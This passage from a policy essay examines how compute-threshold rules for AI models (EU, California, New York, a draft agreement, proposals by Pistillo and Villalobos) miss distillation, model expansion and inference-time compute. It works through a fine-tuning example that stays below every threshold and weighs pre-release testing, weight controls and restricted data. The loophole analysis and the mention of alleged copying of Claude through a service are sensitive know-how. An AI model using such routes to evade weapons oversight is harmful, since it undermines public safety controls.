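Whether the remedies cover Qwen3-4B depends on the starting threshold. With the EU's threshold of 10^25, neither would, because both its teachers are below 10^25 and Qwen3-4B itself is below 10^24. With a ceiling of 10^24, both would. In either case the regulator would have to know which model was the teacher, which is not in a compute record.

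Model expansion adds new parameters to a small trained model to make a larger one, which learns faster because part of it has already been trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. At the top of that range, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match an ordinary run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to between a fifth and a half of its usual level. Model expansion is easier to manage than distillation because it saves less compute and the second run still needs a lot.

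The last gap is the compute a model uses to answer a question. A model can use more by writing many answers and choosing among them, or by reasoning for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times more compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, they expect gains to level off except in mathematics and coding. They would convert the extra compute into its training equivalent and add it to the total, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as one trained with 10^26.

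That remedy seems impractical for open-weight models. The developer doesn't control how long other people run the model on each question, so the same weights could be legal on one computer and illegal on another. Extra computation during answering also replaces more training in some subjects than in others. In OpenAI's biology test, taking the most common of several answers brought no improvement.

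Retrieval is not one of the four gaps. Even under the last remedy, it would barely count toward the ceiling, because reading a few papers takes very little compute.

An early version of California's Senate Bill 1047 took a broader approach. It would have covered a model if its training could reasonably be expected to make it perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a rule can account for better training methods without regulators having to estimate how much compute each one saves. But it would have relied on general benchmarks, which can miss an improvement in one branch of biology. Legislators removed the provision before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed.

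### One model under each rule

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. By the 6ND rule, the pretraining takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under a ceiling of 10^24. A small company then trains the model on a billion tokens of specialist answers from a much larger model, which takes another 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and connects it to a private library of scientific papers.

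| Rule | Pretraining | Training on a teacher's answers | Adding the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | Approval and monitoring | No report needed | No effect |
| EU | Basic duties, no presumption of systemic risk | Company does not become a provider | No effect |
| California and New York | Below the threshold | Still below the threshold | No effect |
| Proposals by Pistillo and Villalobos, with a 10^24 ceiling | Below the ceiling | Covered if the regulator learns of the teacher | Practically no effect |

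The company's training added less than 0.01% to the model's compute. Only the proposals on distillation would cover it, and only if someone disclosed the teacher model's role. This kind of training also worked best in the hazardous-chemistry experiment.

The rules work better if the company uses much more compute for the later training. Suppose it uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s about five months at the speed the draft assumes. The draft agreement would prohibit that run. Pistillo and Villalobos would add the new compute to the original because it exceeds 15% of the original, and the total of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the ceiling. The EU's modifier test still would not apply, since the new compute is only 22% of the original, and the model would remain far below the American thresholds.

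A legislator could improve these results with little effort by requiring a model's compute total to carry over to modified versions. Anyone who published a modified model would have to state the compute inherited from earlier versions, the compute added and any teacher models used. That would close the loophole that lets one company continue training another's model while each stays below a threshold. It would do little about people who never publish their modified models, who should worry a weapons regulator most.

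### Controls that do not count compute

One addition to a ceiling would require developers, before they publish a model's weights, to test what further training could do to it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The test would have to include retrieval and fine-tuning on both specialist literature and answers from the strongest available teacher model, because a test that left out any of these could underestimate what an outsider could achieve.

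The cost would vary widely. Computing for a small model might cost less than $100, while the adversary OpenAI imagined had a budget of millions of dollars. Developers would also need specialists, suitable data and good tests. For all but the largest models, these might cost more than the computing. A government laboratory could do the work for small developers, which would also keep the most sensitive data and the models deliberately made more dangerous in fewer places.

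The main objection is that the test result can go out of date. Someone could publish a better teacher model or new data after the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. A regulator could require a safety margin, but nobody has a good way to decide how large it should be. Someone must also set the score at which a model fails, and OpenAI did not share its thresholds with METR.

Such a requirement would go well beyond current American state law. New York's original act banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required an annual independent audit, but Cooley reports that the amended version dropped both provisions. The draft agreement would be easier to adapt, because inspectors could already obtain copies of models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, and its technical body could test new models to help it adjust the limits. That body could add worst-case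 fine-tuning to its tests without much more access.

A ceiling could also come with controls on the weights of models above it, including older models and any trained under an exemption. Their owners would have to keep the weights secure and offer the models only through monitored services. This would make it harder to run a strong model privately or to secretly train another model on its outputs. New York will require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but it doesn't prevent them from releasing those weights.

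The burden would fall largely on people with legitimate uses. Scientists could no longer study the strongest models closely, hospitals might have to send private data to an outside service, and small companies would depend on a few large suppliers. Security would also be expensive, especially against a foreign government.

The main objection is that the policy comes too late for models whose weights are already public. Controls could still keep the next generation's weights private, which would limit how strong a teacher model anyone could use to train another. The alleged copying of Claude also suggests that outsiders would copy some of a model's ability even through a monitored service.

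Scher and colleagues make a related argument for stopping early. They write that once someone has trained a model that can cause catastrophic harm simply by being run, a government must control the use of models as well as their training, which they consider much more invasive. If an existing open-weight model already gives meaningful help with weapons, it is too late for a ceiling on new training to work alone.

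The remaining control is to limit access to the most hazardous data. Scientists could keep a small set of sensitive results in a secure database and screen anyone who asks to use it, while leaving the rest of biology and chemistry open. Unlike a compute count, this could affect fine-tuning and retrieval equally, since both need the data. The protein experiments give this some support, because the models needed data on a virus family to make good predictions about it.

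This would slow legitimate research, including work on vaccines and treatments, and someone would have to run the database and decide who may use it. A narrow restriction would be less of a burden but might miss results that become hazardous only in combination.

It would also face legal objections in countries that strongly protect speech. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law as a precedent for restricting AI research, and the comparison applies even more directly to scientific data. Since 1946, the United States has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled.

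The main practical difficulty is that much of the relevant science is already public. Data restrictions would work best for unpublished results and for collections that are expensive to assemble. They would also have to cover models trained on the restricted data, because those models can reveal some of it in their answers.
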